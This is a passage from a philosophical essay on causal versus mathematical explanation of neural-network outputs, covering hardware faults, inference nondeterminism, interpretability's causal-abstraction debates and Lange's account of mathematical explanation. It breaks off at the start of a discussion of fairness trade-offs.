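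The physical causes Fetzer had in mind include cosmic rays. When these strike the atmosphere, they produce showers of particles, and a particle that hits a chip can change a bit without damaging the hardware, which engineers call a soft error. Durán describes tests from the 1990s in which IBM placed nearly 1,000 memory devices at different altitudes. Errors increased with altitude, and almost none occurred in caves. Moving a device into a cave changes its exposure to particles but not its program, so the comparison is good evidence that the particles cause the errors.

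The effect of a changed bit on a neural network depends greatly on which bit changes. Many networks store each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for a power of 2 (the exponent), and 23 for the remaining digits. Take a weight of 0.5. If the last of the 32 bits changes, the weight changes by about 0.00000006. If the first bit of the exponent changes, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The two events are physically nearly the same, since in each case one memory cell gains some charge.

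*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong et al., 2019) measured such effects by changing single bits in software in 19 image classifiers. Most of the networks had at least one weight in which changing a single bit reduced accuracy by more than 90%. In a typical network, 40% to 50% of the weights had a bit that could reduce accuracy by more than 10% if changed. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) searched for the most damaging combination of bits in a ResNet-18, the design that the mammogram system uses. This version stored its weights in a more compact format with 93 million bits in total. Changing 13 bits chosen by the search reduced its accuracy on a standard set of photographs from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Changing 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

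Because these researchers changed the bits deliberately, their experiments show what a fault would do but not how often faults occur. Meta's engineers reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training the language model Llama 3 on 16,384 graphics processors. They attributed most of the interruptions to hardware, and six of them to silent data corruption, in which a chip gives a wrong result without any warning. An earlier report from Meta, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit and colleagues, 2021), describes a defective processor core that returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly.

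Some hardware faults are absences rather than events like a particle strike. Durán also discusses Intel's Pentium processor of the 1990s, which divided numbers using a table of 1,066 entries built into the chip. Five entries were missing, so the chip sometimes fetched 0 where it should have fetched 2. The missing entries explain the wrong quotients, but under Salmon's and Dowe's theories an absence cannot be a genuine cause. Under interventionism it can, because filling in the entries would have corrected the answers.

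Buijsman can accept all these cases. He could say that a machine with a corrupted weight is running a different abstract network, whose output follows from its own weights. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the machine began running a different network between one mammogram and the next. The file on the disk hasn't changed, so the explanation has to mention what happened in the memory.

### The same prompt and eighty different answers

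Outputs can also vary when nothing is broken. Most language models choose each token partly at random. Users can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to 0, so that the model always picks the token with the highest score, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. They received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

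All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a single token, everything that follows can differ too, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

The variation starts with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8 and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. When two tokens have almost the same score, a much smaller difference than this can determine which one the model outputs.

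Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition, and Horace He and colleagues found why that order changes from one request to the next. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had instead blamed the parallel circuits in graphics processors, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the researchers rewrote the relevant parts of the software to add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

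This is a convincing causal explanation by Woodward's standard, because the researchers identified a factor and changed how the system responded to it, and the variation disappeared. The explanation also includes other users' requests sent at about the same time, which are in neither the weights nor the prompt.

The hardware and the batch size can also change a model's output. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the type and number of graphics processors and the batch size, again with random choice turned off. For a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The model used a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, and using 32 bits for the calculations removed nearly all the variation.

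These results are a problem for Buijsman, who says that a machine will give the same answers as the abstract system as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. In the Feynman experiment, both conditions could hold for all 80 different answers. He could reply that the abstract system includes the order of addition, and that the other requests in the batch are part of its input. The answers would then follow mathematically from the whole server program and everything its users sent, rather than from the language model alone.

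Durán argues in *Varying the explanatory span* that the equations scientists start from don't fully explain a computer simulation's results. The explanation has to cite the model the computer actually runs, with all its approximations. This seems right, and it applies equally to neural networks that their designers describe with exact real numbers.

Durán's main example, a simulation by the physicists Woolfson and Pert, is less convincing. It models a satellite that a planet's gravity stretches and squeezes as it orbits. The orbit's eccentricity, e, which measures how far it departs from a circle, drifts downwards over time. Durán attributes the drift to round-off errors, but the simulated satellite loses energy through internal friction while its angular momentum stays constant. In the equations he quotes, losing energy shrinks the orbit's size, a, and constant angular momentum keeps a(1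 − e²) fixed, so e has to fall even if the arithmetic is perfect. When Woolfson and Pert say that the orbit rounds off, they mean that it becomes more circular. To find out whether rounding contributes to the drift, someone would have to repeat the simulation with more digits, as Yuan and colleagues did with their language model.

### Heat, timing and bit values

A full trace of the run on (3, 1) would include the bits, but also the current the chip draws, the heat and faint radio waves it gives off, and the exact, slightly fluctuating value of every voltage. The trace wouldn't show which of these features matter, so Hitchcock's objection to Salmon in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (1995) applies here too. The problem is worse on a chip than with the chalk on a billiard ball, because Salmon's conserved quantities include energy, and therefore heat, which normally has nothing to do with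 why y is 2. The answer depends on the bit pattern of h1, which is not a conserved quantity.

Salmon's suggestion of adding facts about probability would help here. Suppose the chip reads any voltage above 0.6 volts as 1. Once we know that a cell is above the threshold, learning that it is at 0.81 volts rather than 0.79 doesn't change the probability that the screen will show 2. So whether the voltage is above the threshold is relevant, but its exact value isn't. Considering interventions leads to the same conclusion, because raising the voltage from 0.79 to 0.81 doesn't change what the chip reads, but lowering it to 0.1 changes a 1 to a 0.

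The adder's exact speed is irrelevant to the explanation as long as every carry arrives in time. A clock determines when the registers store the adder's output, and if the last carry has arrived by then, it makes no difference whether it took one nanosecond or half of one. But if the clock runs so fast that the register stores the sum of 3 and −1 before any carry has arrived, the result is wrong. Without carries, 00000011 and 11111111 add up to 11111100, which is −4. ReLU turns this into 0, so h1 is 0. If the rest of the calculation is correct, the screen shows a distance of 0 between 3 and 1, and the adder's delay is part of the explanation. Heat can also become relevant, because it can slow transistors down so much that the carries arrive too late.

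Whether a bit matters also depends on the program. To illustrate this, Durán compares two operators in the programming language C. The operator "&&" gives true if neither number is zero, while "&" compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives a nonzero result, which counts as true, only if they have a 1 in the same place. Suppose a is 6 (110 in binary), b is 4 (100), and a soft error changes the leftmost 1 in a to 0. Now a is 2 (010), which shares no 1 with b, so "&" changes from true to false. But a is still not zero, so "&&" remains true. The same change in the same memory cell affects one program's result and not the other's, so we can't determine which result changes from a description of the cell alone. Durán's own example, in which a and b are both 4 and the error turns a into 0, doesn't show this. He says that only "&" would change its result, but both would, because "&&" also requires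 a to be nonzero.

Salmon's and Dowe's theories therefore serve a different purpose from the one Erasmus and colleagues had in mind. We can use them to confirm that a physical connection exists between the cells that store h1 and the digit on the screen. To say which features of that connection explain the digit, we need to know what would have changed the digit.

### A chip that is not organised like its network

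Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness, includes a detailed method for describing a system's causal structure. The method calculates how each possible state of the system's units affects the probabilities of the system's next state. It also measures how much more the whole system constrains its own past and future than its parts do separately.

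Findlay and colleagues (2024) applied this method in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* to a small system of simple on-off units and a basic computer programmed to simulate it perfectly. The system formed a single integrated whole, but the computer broke up into many small, separate groups of components. Programming the computer to simulate a different system did not give it that system's structure either. On this analysis, a computer's physical causal structure depends mainly on how its circuits are connected and not on what it simulates.

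The trace of the small network makes this result plausible. In the network's diagram, arrows lead from h1 and h2 to y. On the chip, the cells that store h1 have no direct connection to the cells that store y. Both sets of cells connect to shared wires, registers and an adder, and this layout would be the same if the chip were running a spreadsheet.

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the opposite view in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He argued that if a computer simulates a brain neuron by neuron, voltages in the computer will affect one another in a pattern that mirrors the causal pattern among the neurons. His view also fits the small network if we choose the right physical variables. One is the state of the cells for h1 just after the processor writes to them, and another is the state of the cells for y at the end of the run. Changing the first to the pattern for 5 changes the second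 to the pattern for 5. We can do the same for h2, so the two arrows in the diagram describe dependences between physical states.

Chalmers seems to disagree with Findlay and colleagues because they count different things as causal structure. The dependence of y on h1 holds only while the right program is in memory. Integrated information theory defines causal structure over all the states a computer could be in, including those in which its memory contains other instructions, so the dependence does not show up as a lasting feature of the hardware. Woodward's definition requires only that X make a difference to Y in given background circumstances, and the stored program can be one of these. Similarly, striking a dry match causes it to light, even though it would not light without oxygen in the room.

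Woodward's standard is better suited to explaining an output, because the question is about a run in which the program was in memory. Integrated information theory may still be right that this chip differs in some important way from one with a separate circuit for each neuron. The second chip would have permanent parts corresponding to h1, h2 and y, with wires between them where the diagram has arrows. But overwriting h1 with 5 would make the screen show 5 on both chips.

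## Whether the algorithm ascribed to a network is discovered or chosen

When researchers say that a network compares the objects within each of two pairs and then compares the results, they rely on their own choice of map from the network's activations to the variables of an algorithm. If almost any algorithm would fit the network under some map, citing one of those algorithms as the network's mechanism explains nothing.

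### Rocks that compute

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that nearly any object implements nearly any computation if implementation requires only a mapping from the object's successive states to the computation's steps. On this simple view, a rock warming in the sun can implement the small network that computes |x1 − x2|. For the input (3, 1), the network's middle layer has the values h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, and its output is y = 2. We can let the rock's temperature at noon stand for the inputs, its temperature at one o'clock for the middle layer, and its temperature at two o'clock for the output. Under a different mapping, the same temperatures would implement a tax calculation.

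As Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, these arguments treat the state of a computation as one undivided item and place almost no limits on the map. David Chalmers replied by describing a computation as a combinatorial state automaton, whose state at each moment is a list of components. For an object to implement it, the map must assign a separate part of the object to each component, and the causal relations among the parts must match the computation's rules, even for states that never occurred. One part of the rock would have to stand for h1 and another for y, and if the first had been in the state for 5, the second would have ended up in the state for 5. Labelling the rock's temperatures does not make this true. A laptop meets these requirements, because if a programmer overwrites h1 with 5, the screen shows 5.

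Chalmers's condition is close to constructive abstraction, in which a network and an algorithm agree under interventions, as the four-input network and its circuit do. But constructive abstraction requires a separate group of neurons for each variable in the algorithm, and trained networks rarely have such groups. Researchers therefore re-describe the network first, which brings back the problem Chalmers's condition was meant to solve, that a permissive enough mapping lets a system count as implementing almost any algorithm.

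### The same circuit in other variables

A translation describes the same system in different variables without losing information, so each setting of the old variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the new ones. Rotating a layer's activations is an example.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the idea with the circuit for matching pairs, where B1 and B2 record whether the values in each pair are equal and C compares the two. Now consider a second circuit with the same inputs:

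D1 = 1 if the first two inputs are equal, otherwise 0

D2 = 1 if the two pairs match, otherwise 0

C = D2

Here D2 computes the answer in one step from the four inputs, and nothing uses D1. We can still translate the second circuit into the first by setting B1 equal to D1 and setting B2 to 1 whenever D1 equals D2. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), D1 and D2 are both 0, so B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, as in the first circuit.

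The difficulty is matching interventions between the two circuits. In the first circuit, setting B1 to 1 on this input changes C from 0 to 1. In the second, setting D1 to 1 changes nothing else. To imitate the intervention on B1, we also have to replace the rule for D2 with one that only checks whether the last two inputs are equal. D2 then becomes 1, and so does C. Geiger, Harding and Icard call any operation that turns one causal model into another an "interventional", of which hard interventions are the simplest kind.

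They call an algorithm H an abstraction under translation of a system L if H is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of L. They propose this as the definition of implementation, so what a system implements depends on which translations we permit. If we permit all of them, the second circuit implements the first, although D1 is idle and no single variable records whether the last two inputs are equal.

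### Every algorithm for a task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much unlimited translation lets in. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction under translation of every network that solves it. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
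3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are mild for a large network. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second. Nikolaou and colleagues' work on recovering prompts is evidence that trained transformers satisfy it too.

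The proof uses the second and third assumptions to have the map carry out the algorithm, with the network contributing only a record of the input and a way to produce each output. Since a layer's activations determine the input, the map can recover the input from them and look up the values that the algorithm's variables would have. After an intervention, the map can select activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's output.

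Sutter and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which Geiger, Wu and colleagues looked for the pair-matching algorithm in a trained network, but replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend and stretch the activations as well as rotate them. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy fell sharply in the last layer, which suggested that the algorithm's variables were located earlier. With the more flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. Accuracy with this map also exceeded 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

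They found the same in language models that had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The algorithm identifies which of the two people is giving and returns the other name. They used four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, and the two smallest never learn the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm still fitted untrained models of all four sizes almost perfectly. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. So a high score with a very flexible map doesn't show that the network can do the task, let alone how it does it.

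However, the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and researchers may not be able to find it. For the pair-matching algorithm that stores the first object, the flexible map's accuracy stayed near 50%. The map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but when Sutter and colleagues trained it on 1.28 million, its accuracy never exceeded 55% even on those examples. They suspect the map was too small to represent the complicated function the proof requires.

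### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

Many algorithms can fit one network, even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability identify a unique explanation. They trained a network with two middle layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

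Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. The network for |x1 − x2| follows the second algorithm when its inputs are 0 or 1, because h1 is 1 only for (1, 0) and h2 is 1 only for (0, 1).

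Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started from two algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

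One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is x1 + x2, where each input is 0 or 1. The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" if we count any activation above 0 as "true", and "both inputs are 1" if we count only 2 as "true".

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each middle layer rose from two to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

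These counts overstate the problem for two reasons. First, a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be what the network relies on when it runs as a whole, since other parts may compute the output. Second, apart from some added noise, the network has only four possible inputs, so an interchange can be tested on only 16 pairs of base and source, and many explanations can pass so small a test. Méloux and colleagues do report 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but these circuits also only had to reproduce the output.

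Research on language models suggests that a model can have many different circuits for a task without using many different algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied the task of continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, so that after "A B C D" and later "A B C" the model should write "D". The circuits found with common tokens differed from those found with rare ones. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. The search apparently keeps some redundant connections and drops others, and small differences in the data affect which ones it keeps.

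This result may not hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports alternative circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families, and found alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

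### Linear maps only

The most common restriction permits only linear maps, such as rotations, partly because later parts of a network can easily use information that is linear in the activations. The results of Sutter and colleagues also seem to favour this restriction. In the 410-million-weight model, a flexible map fitted the name-completion algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, whereas the fit of a linear map improved roughly in step with the model's learning of the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps but admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

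Restricting the analysis to linear maps can exclude variables that a network really uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that learned to repeat lists of symbols. No linear map separates a symbol's identity from its place in the list, because the networks recorded the identity in the direction of the activations and the place in their size.

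Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a thought experiment that we can put into numbers. Suppose a language model has a neuron g that is −1 if the subject of a sentence is "man" and 1 if it is "woman", but nothing in the model uses g. Another neuron, n, makes the verb plural if it is above 0. One man and one woman both take a singular verb, so n is −0.5 for both. Now describe the two neurons as

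u = g + n

v = n − g

which is a 45-degree rotation, apart from a change of scale. For "man", u is −1.5 and v is 0.5. For "woman", u is 0.5 and v is −1.5. If we run the model on "man" but give u its value for "woman", then u and v are both 0.5. Translating back gives g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the verb becomes plural. The experiment makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, when in fact the model never uses gender for this. The variable u has simply connected an idle record of gender to a neuron that controls the verb.

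Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature, and they found this one in the language model Pythia-1b. Rotations alone had a limited effect, but with a rotation followed by a linear map of just two dimensions, they could use the subject's gender to change the verb.

Their other example is more worrying because a researcher could easily believe it. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, carry the 1 and get 91. One hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, was that language models might use a similar "carry" variable. Using the same type of map, the researchers found a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to do this, since removing the carry changed the answer from 91 to 81. Yet when they deleted both dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge that the model could be compensating for the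 deleted dimensions. But they could also make the supposed carry change answers by amounts other than 10, so it is probably not the model's own carry.

### New inputs and simple algorithms

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs that researchers didn't use to build it. Sutter and colleagues tested this in the name-completion task by finding the map with one set of names and testing it on entirely different names. The flexible map no longer worked on the untrained model, but it still fitted the trained model perfectly, and a linear map fitted the trained model reasonably well. This is the clearest evidence that an algorithm's fit depends on something about the trained network.

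The new inputs have to differ enough from those used to fit the map. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but the names were not, and the flexible map passed even on untrained models. Even a demanding test may not expose a parasite feature, because the model's record of gender and its control over the verb can both extend to new sentences. The maps in *Parasite Features* worked on sentences and sums held back for testing. So generalisation is good evidence against a memorised map, but it doesn't show that the network itself makes the connections in the map.

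Simplicity seems a natural way to choose among the algorithms that remain, but it could apply either to the algorithm or to the map from the network's activations to the algorithm. The simplest map leaves the activations as they are, which makes the whole network the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. The simplest algorithm, however, may need a very complicated map. Judging the two together requires deciding how much complexity to accept in one to simplify the other. Sutter and colleagues recall that researchers faced the same problem with probes and never agreed on a solution.

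Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to single out one explanation. It did not do so in their experiments, and they ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. Geiger, Harding and Icard are more favourable to simplicity. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compact solutions, which would make a simple algorithm more likely to predict what a network does next. That is a reason to test the simple algorithm first, but the network may still have learned a more complicated one.

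### Which operations count as interventions

Another approach restricts the operations that a map may use. Geiger, Harding and Icard require these operations to obey the same laws as hard interventions. For example, changing two different variables must have the same result in either order. They call a set of operations that meets this requirement an intervention algebra. But every translation of the kind they consider produces such a set, so the requirement doesn't exclude the second pair-matching circuit.

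A stricter rule would permit only hard interventions on the network's own neurons. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show how easily a translation breaks this rule. Suppose X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1, and we translate them into Y1, which is 1 if they differ, and Y2, which equals X2. To set X1 to 0, we must copy the value of Y2 into Y1. This is not a hard intervention, because the new value of Y1 depends on the current value of Y2.

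The stricter rule excludes the second pair-matching circuit, because imitating the change to B1 meant writing a new rule for D2. But it also excludes rotations. In the tiny network with h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2, setting x1 to 1 while leaving x2 alone means setting h1 to 0.94 − 0.34x2, which depends on x2. The stricter rule would therefore exclude the best evidence that a trained network compares pairs, along with the spurious cases.

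Zaghw and colleagues find a class of translations that always preserve an algorithm's fit to a network. If each variable of an algorithm corresponds to a block of neurons, we can re-describe the neurons within each block however we like, or move them to new positions, and the algorithm will still fit. Any translation outside this class breaks the fit for at least one possible algorithm. Researchers who agree on the blocks can therefore use different coordinates inside them and still agree on the algorithm, but the theorem doesn't determine which blocks to start with.

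We could also require that an intervention leave the network in a state that it reaches on some input. This excludes the parasite feature in the numerical example, because g is never 0 in normal use. The original four-input network passes, since every interchange on its two groups puts it in a state that another input would produce. But as *Parasite Features* points out, a model may reach the altered state on other inputs, so a parasite feature could sometimes pass too.

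### True but not explanatory

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the triviality result. If any translation is allowed, a network implements every algorithm that Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers, and we can use the translation to control the network in terms of each one. They say there is nothing wrong with this on a purely interventionist view. But a true claim about implementation need not be a good explanation. An algorithm helps us predict what a network will do with new inputs or after further training only if its variables are close to how the network itself works.

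Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures of faces match. If the child really compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm that can be mapped onto the child only by listing past pictures and answers gives us no reason to expect this. On this view, the purpose of the explanation determines which maps are allowed, so the restriction may differ between brains and networks, or from one task to another.

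This answer makes sense of the experiment with new names, but it overstates what unrestricted maps show. Such a map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and overwrite a whole layer to produce that result. The output then follows the algorithm because the researcher's map does, not because the network's own parts are connected in that way.

Interventionists can express this objection in their own terms. In the second pair-matching circuit, the operation that imitates a change to B1 sets D1 and rewrites the rule for D2. It affects C only through D2, so it fails Woodward's third condition for an intervention on D1 with respect to C. But it counts as an intervention on B1 if we describe the circuit with B1 and B2. Woodward's conditions can therefore exclude the operation only after we have chosen which variables to use.

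### Variables in other sciences

Needing to choose variables doesn't make an explanation less causal, because every science has to do it. Suppose two identical pendulums are connected by a weak spring. If we describe them by their positions, a and b, each constantly affects the other and the motion looks complicated. If we use a + b and a − b instead, each new variable oscillates at its own steady rate, unaffected by the other. This is the same 45-degree rotation that produced the parasite feature. Physicists use it because it makes the motion easier to explain, and they still regard the motion as having causes.

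Williams and colleagues draw a similar lesson from biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. They reject the assumption that a neural network has one true decomposition. Some methods find more or fewer features in the same network depending on the researcher's settings, but Williams and colleagues see this as a problem only if one expects a single correct list. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

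Their pluralism is reasonable as long as the chosen variables can turn out to be wrong. If one pendulum is longer than the other, a + b and a − b no longer swing independently, whatever the physicist prefers. But if translations are unlimited, the theorem guarantees that some map will fit, so we learn nothing new about the network by finding one.

An algorithm can fail to fit a network if the maps are restricted. When Geiger, Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations, the algorithm that compares both pairs fit their trained network, but the one that stores the first object did not. Although they chose to use rotations, and someone with a different question might have chosen other variables, they could not choose which of the two algorithms would fit.

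## Which questions about a network have causal answers and which have mathematical ones

Someone who asks why a network made a mistake may be asking about one machine, one set of weights, one training run or a whole class of systems. Philosophers who disagree about causal explanation often have different questions of this kind in mind. For the network that grades mammograms, four of them are:

1. Why did the hospital's computer grade this patient's image as dense on Tuesday morning?
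2. Why does the network grade images like this one as dense?
3. Why did training produce a network that does so?
4. Why does every grading system, under certain conditions, make more errors of one kind in one group of patients than in another?

The questions about Tuesday's grade and about training have causal answers. The question about every grading system has a mathematical answer, and the question about images like this one can have either kind.

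### An output as an event and as a value

Suppose a laptop runs the small network that computes |x1 − x2|, receives 3 and 1 on Tuesday morning, and displays 2. Displaying 2 is an event that happens on one machine at one time, and a power cut could have prevented it. That |3 − 1| equals 2 is a mathematical fact, which is true at any time and which nothing could have prevented. People use the word "output" for both, so "Why was the output 2?" is ambiguous.

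Every account of causation considered so far fits the event. Salmon and Dowe would trace charges and currents, a new mechanist would describe how the memory and the adder work together, and Woodward would look for changes that would have produced a different digit. Buijsman accepts that the run is a causal process and objects only that people who want a network explained are asking about something else. That is often true, but when a fault or the size of a server's batch changes an answer, the event itself needs explaining.

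Páez instead divides explananda into single predictions and whole trained models. But a single prediction can be either an event or a value. The function pairs a certain image with "dense" whether or not any hospital runs the network on it. So a question about a single prediction isn't necessarily causal.

A causal explanation of Tuesday's digit will also contain some arithmetic, but that doesn't make it distinctively mathematical. In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013), Lange discusses the electric field around a long charged wire. Physicists explain the field's strength by adding up the contributions of all the wire's segments, which requires an integral. Lange still counts this as a causal explanation, because the integral describes how the causes combine. The sums for h1, h2 and y likewise describe how the laptop's earlier states combined to produce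 the digit.

### Why the mapping is the same on every machine

Swapping the inputs of the small network never changes its output, because the swap only exchanges the activations of h1 and h2, and y is their sum, which doesn't depend on their order. This explanation covers every pair of inputs and uses no facts about hardware.

Buijsman's account fits it well. Geiger, Harding and Icard would cite the same rules but treat them as a causal model, and new mechanists would look for the parts that carry the rules out. Páez would call both causal readings analogies. The right reading depends on the question. "Why does the hospital's system keep grading such images as dense?" is about a series of events, and a good answer describes what the machine does each time. "Why do these weights assign such images to 'dense'?" is about a function. The same list of rules can answer both questions, but the causal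 answer must also include the claim that the machine follows the rules.

Causal explanations can also leave out physical detail, so the mapping's independence of the hardware doesn't settle whether its explanation is causal or mathematical. Lange thinks mathematical explanations differ from causal ones in how strongly they show that the result had to happen.

### Strawberries and pendulums

In Lange's simplest example, a mother tries to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. This explains the failure of a single attempt as well as of every other attempt, so a particular event can have a mathematical explanation.

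Lange accepts that the numbers of strawberries and children are causes of a mother's failure to divide her strawberries evenly among her children. She would have succeeded with one more strawberry, which is enough for the numbers to count as causes on Woodward's account. But Lange denies that the explanation works by citing them *as causes*. He considers it an explanation by constraint, which works by showing that success was mathematically impossible. This is a stronger kind of impossibility than being ruled out by the laws that govern particular forces.

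Lange argues that a fixed number of strawberries is part of the question. He is replying to the objection that strawberries could multiply as the mother hands them out, and that only ordinary causal laws prevent it. He makes the same point about the bridges of Königsberg, which nobody could cross in a single walk that used each bridge exactly once. If a bridge had collapsed before the walker reached it, the walk would not have counted as an attempt at that task.

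This reply also clarifies the role of Buijsman's condition that the code has no bugs and the hardware works. When we ask why the network returns 2 for (3, 1), we presuppose that condition. A laptop with a failed memory cell is not a counterexample, because it didn't carry out the network's rules. But if we ask why the laptop showed 2, a failed cell is a possible answer, and if the code and hardware did work, that fact is part of the explanation.

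Lange's most useful example for networks is a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the weight of another. Any double pendulum has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest. One can show this for a particular pendulum by calculating the forces on it, which gives a causal explanation. Alternatively, one can start from the fact that two angles fix the pendulum's position. Since each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, the possible positions form a surface shaped like a doughnut. If the height of each point on this surface represents the pendulum's potential energy, then

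number of lowest points − number of saddle points + number of highest points = 0,

where the lowest and highest points are those that are lower or higher than everything near them. There must be at least one of each, so there must be at least two saddle points, and the pendulum can rest at all four.

A simple double pendulum and one that has uneven weights and is driven by springs both have at least four resting positions. Calculating the forces on each separately would show this, but would make it look like a coincidence. Lange concludes that only the mathematical explanation accounts for what they have in common. Similarly, we could trace the runs for (3, 1) and (1, 3) on a laptop and again on a hospital server. The four traces would explain each of the four digits, but we need the symmetry of the sum to explain why they all had to agree.

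### Running the explanation backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account also admits explanations that run in the wrong direction. Suppose Mary has divided her strawberries evenly among her three children. Since 23 is not divisible by 3, she didn't have 23 strawberries. This argument uses the same mathematical fact as Lange's and is just as valid. It gives us a reason to believe that she didn't have 23, but it doesn't explain why she didn't. Craver and Povich reverse all of Lange's main examples in this way, including the pendulum.

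They argue that the direction of explanation comes from facts about the natural world, because the mathematics is the same in both directions. The children's portions come from the pile, so the pile explains the portions.

They also describe a way to turn causal explanations into mathematical ones. If a question about the length of a flagpole's shadow already includes the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry remains, and the answer seems to follow by mathematical necessity. Similarly, every output of every network has a mathematical explanation if the question includes the weights, the input and the fact that the hardware works.

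Lange replied in 2018 that in a genuine case, people understand the empirical fact to be part of the task or arrangement they are asking about. Having 23 strawberries is part of the mother's task, but having divided them evenly is not part of what it is to own some number of strawberries. Craver and Povich had already considered this answer, noting that someone can ask why Terry has no knot of a certain kind in the shoelace *he untied*, which makes the untying part of the question. Povich pressed the objection in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020). In *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations* (2025), Lange denies that his account makes such explanations too common or depends on manipulating what they are meant to explain.

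Craver and Povich seem right that an explanation's direction has to come from something other than the mathematics. But their method doesn't reproduce what is valuable in the pendulum case. If we put all the facts about one network into the question, its output follows by arithmetic, yet we learn nothing about any other network. An explanation by constraint is most informative when systems with very different causes all show the same pattern.

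### Errors that no network can equalise

The clearest example of such a pattern comes from research on fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1 for the probability of having some property, such as a disease. They state three conditions that a fair system might have to meet for two groups:

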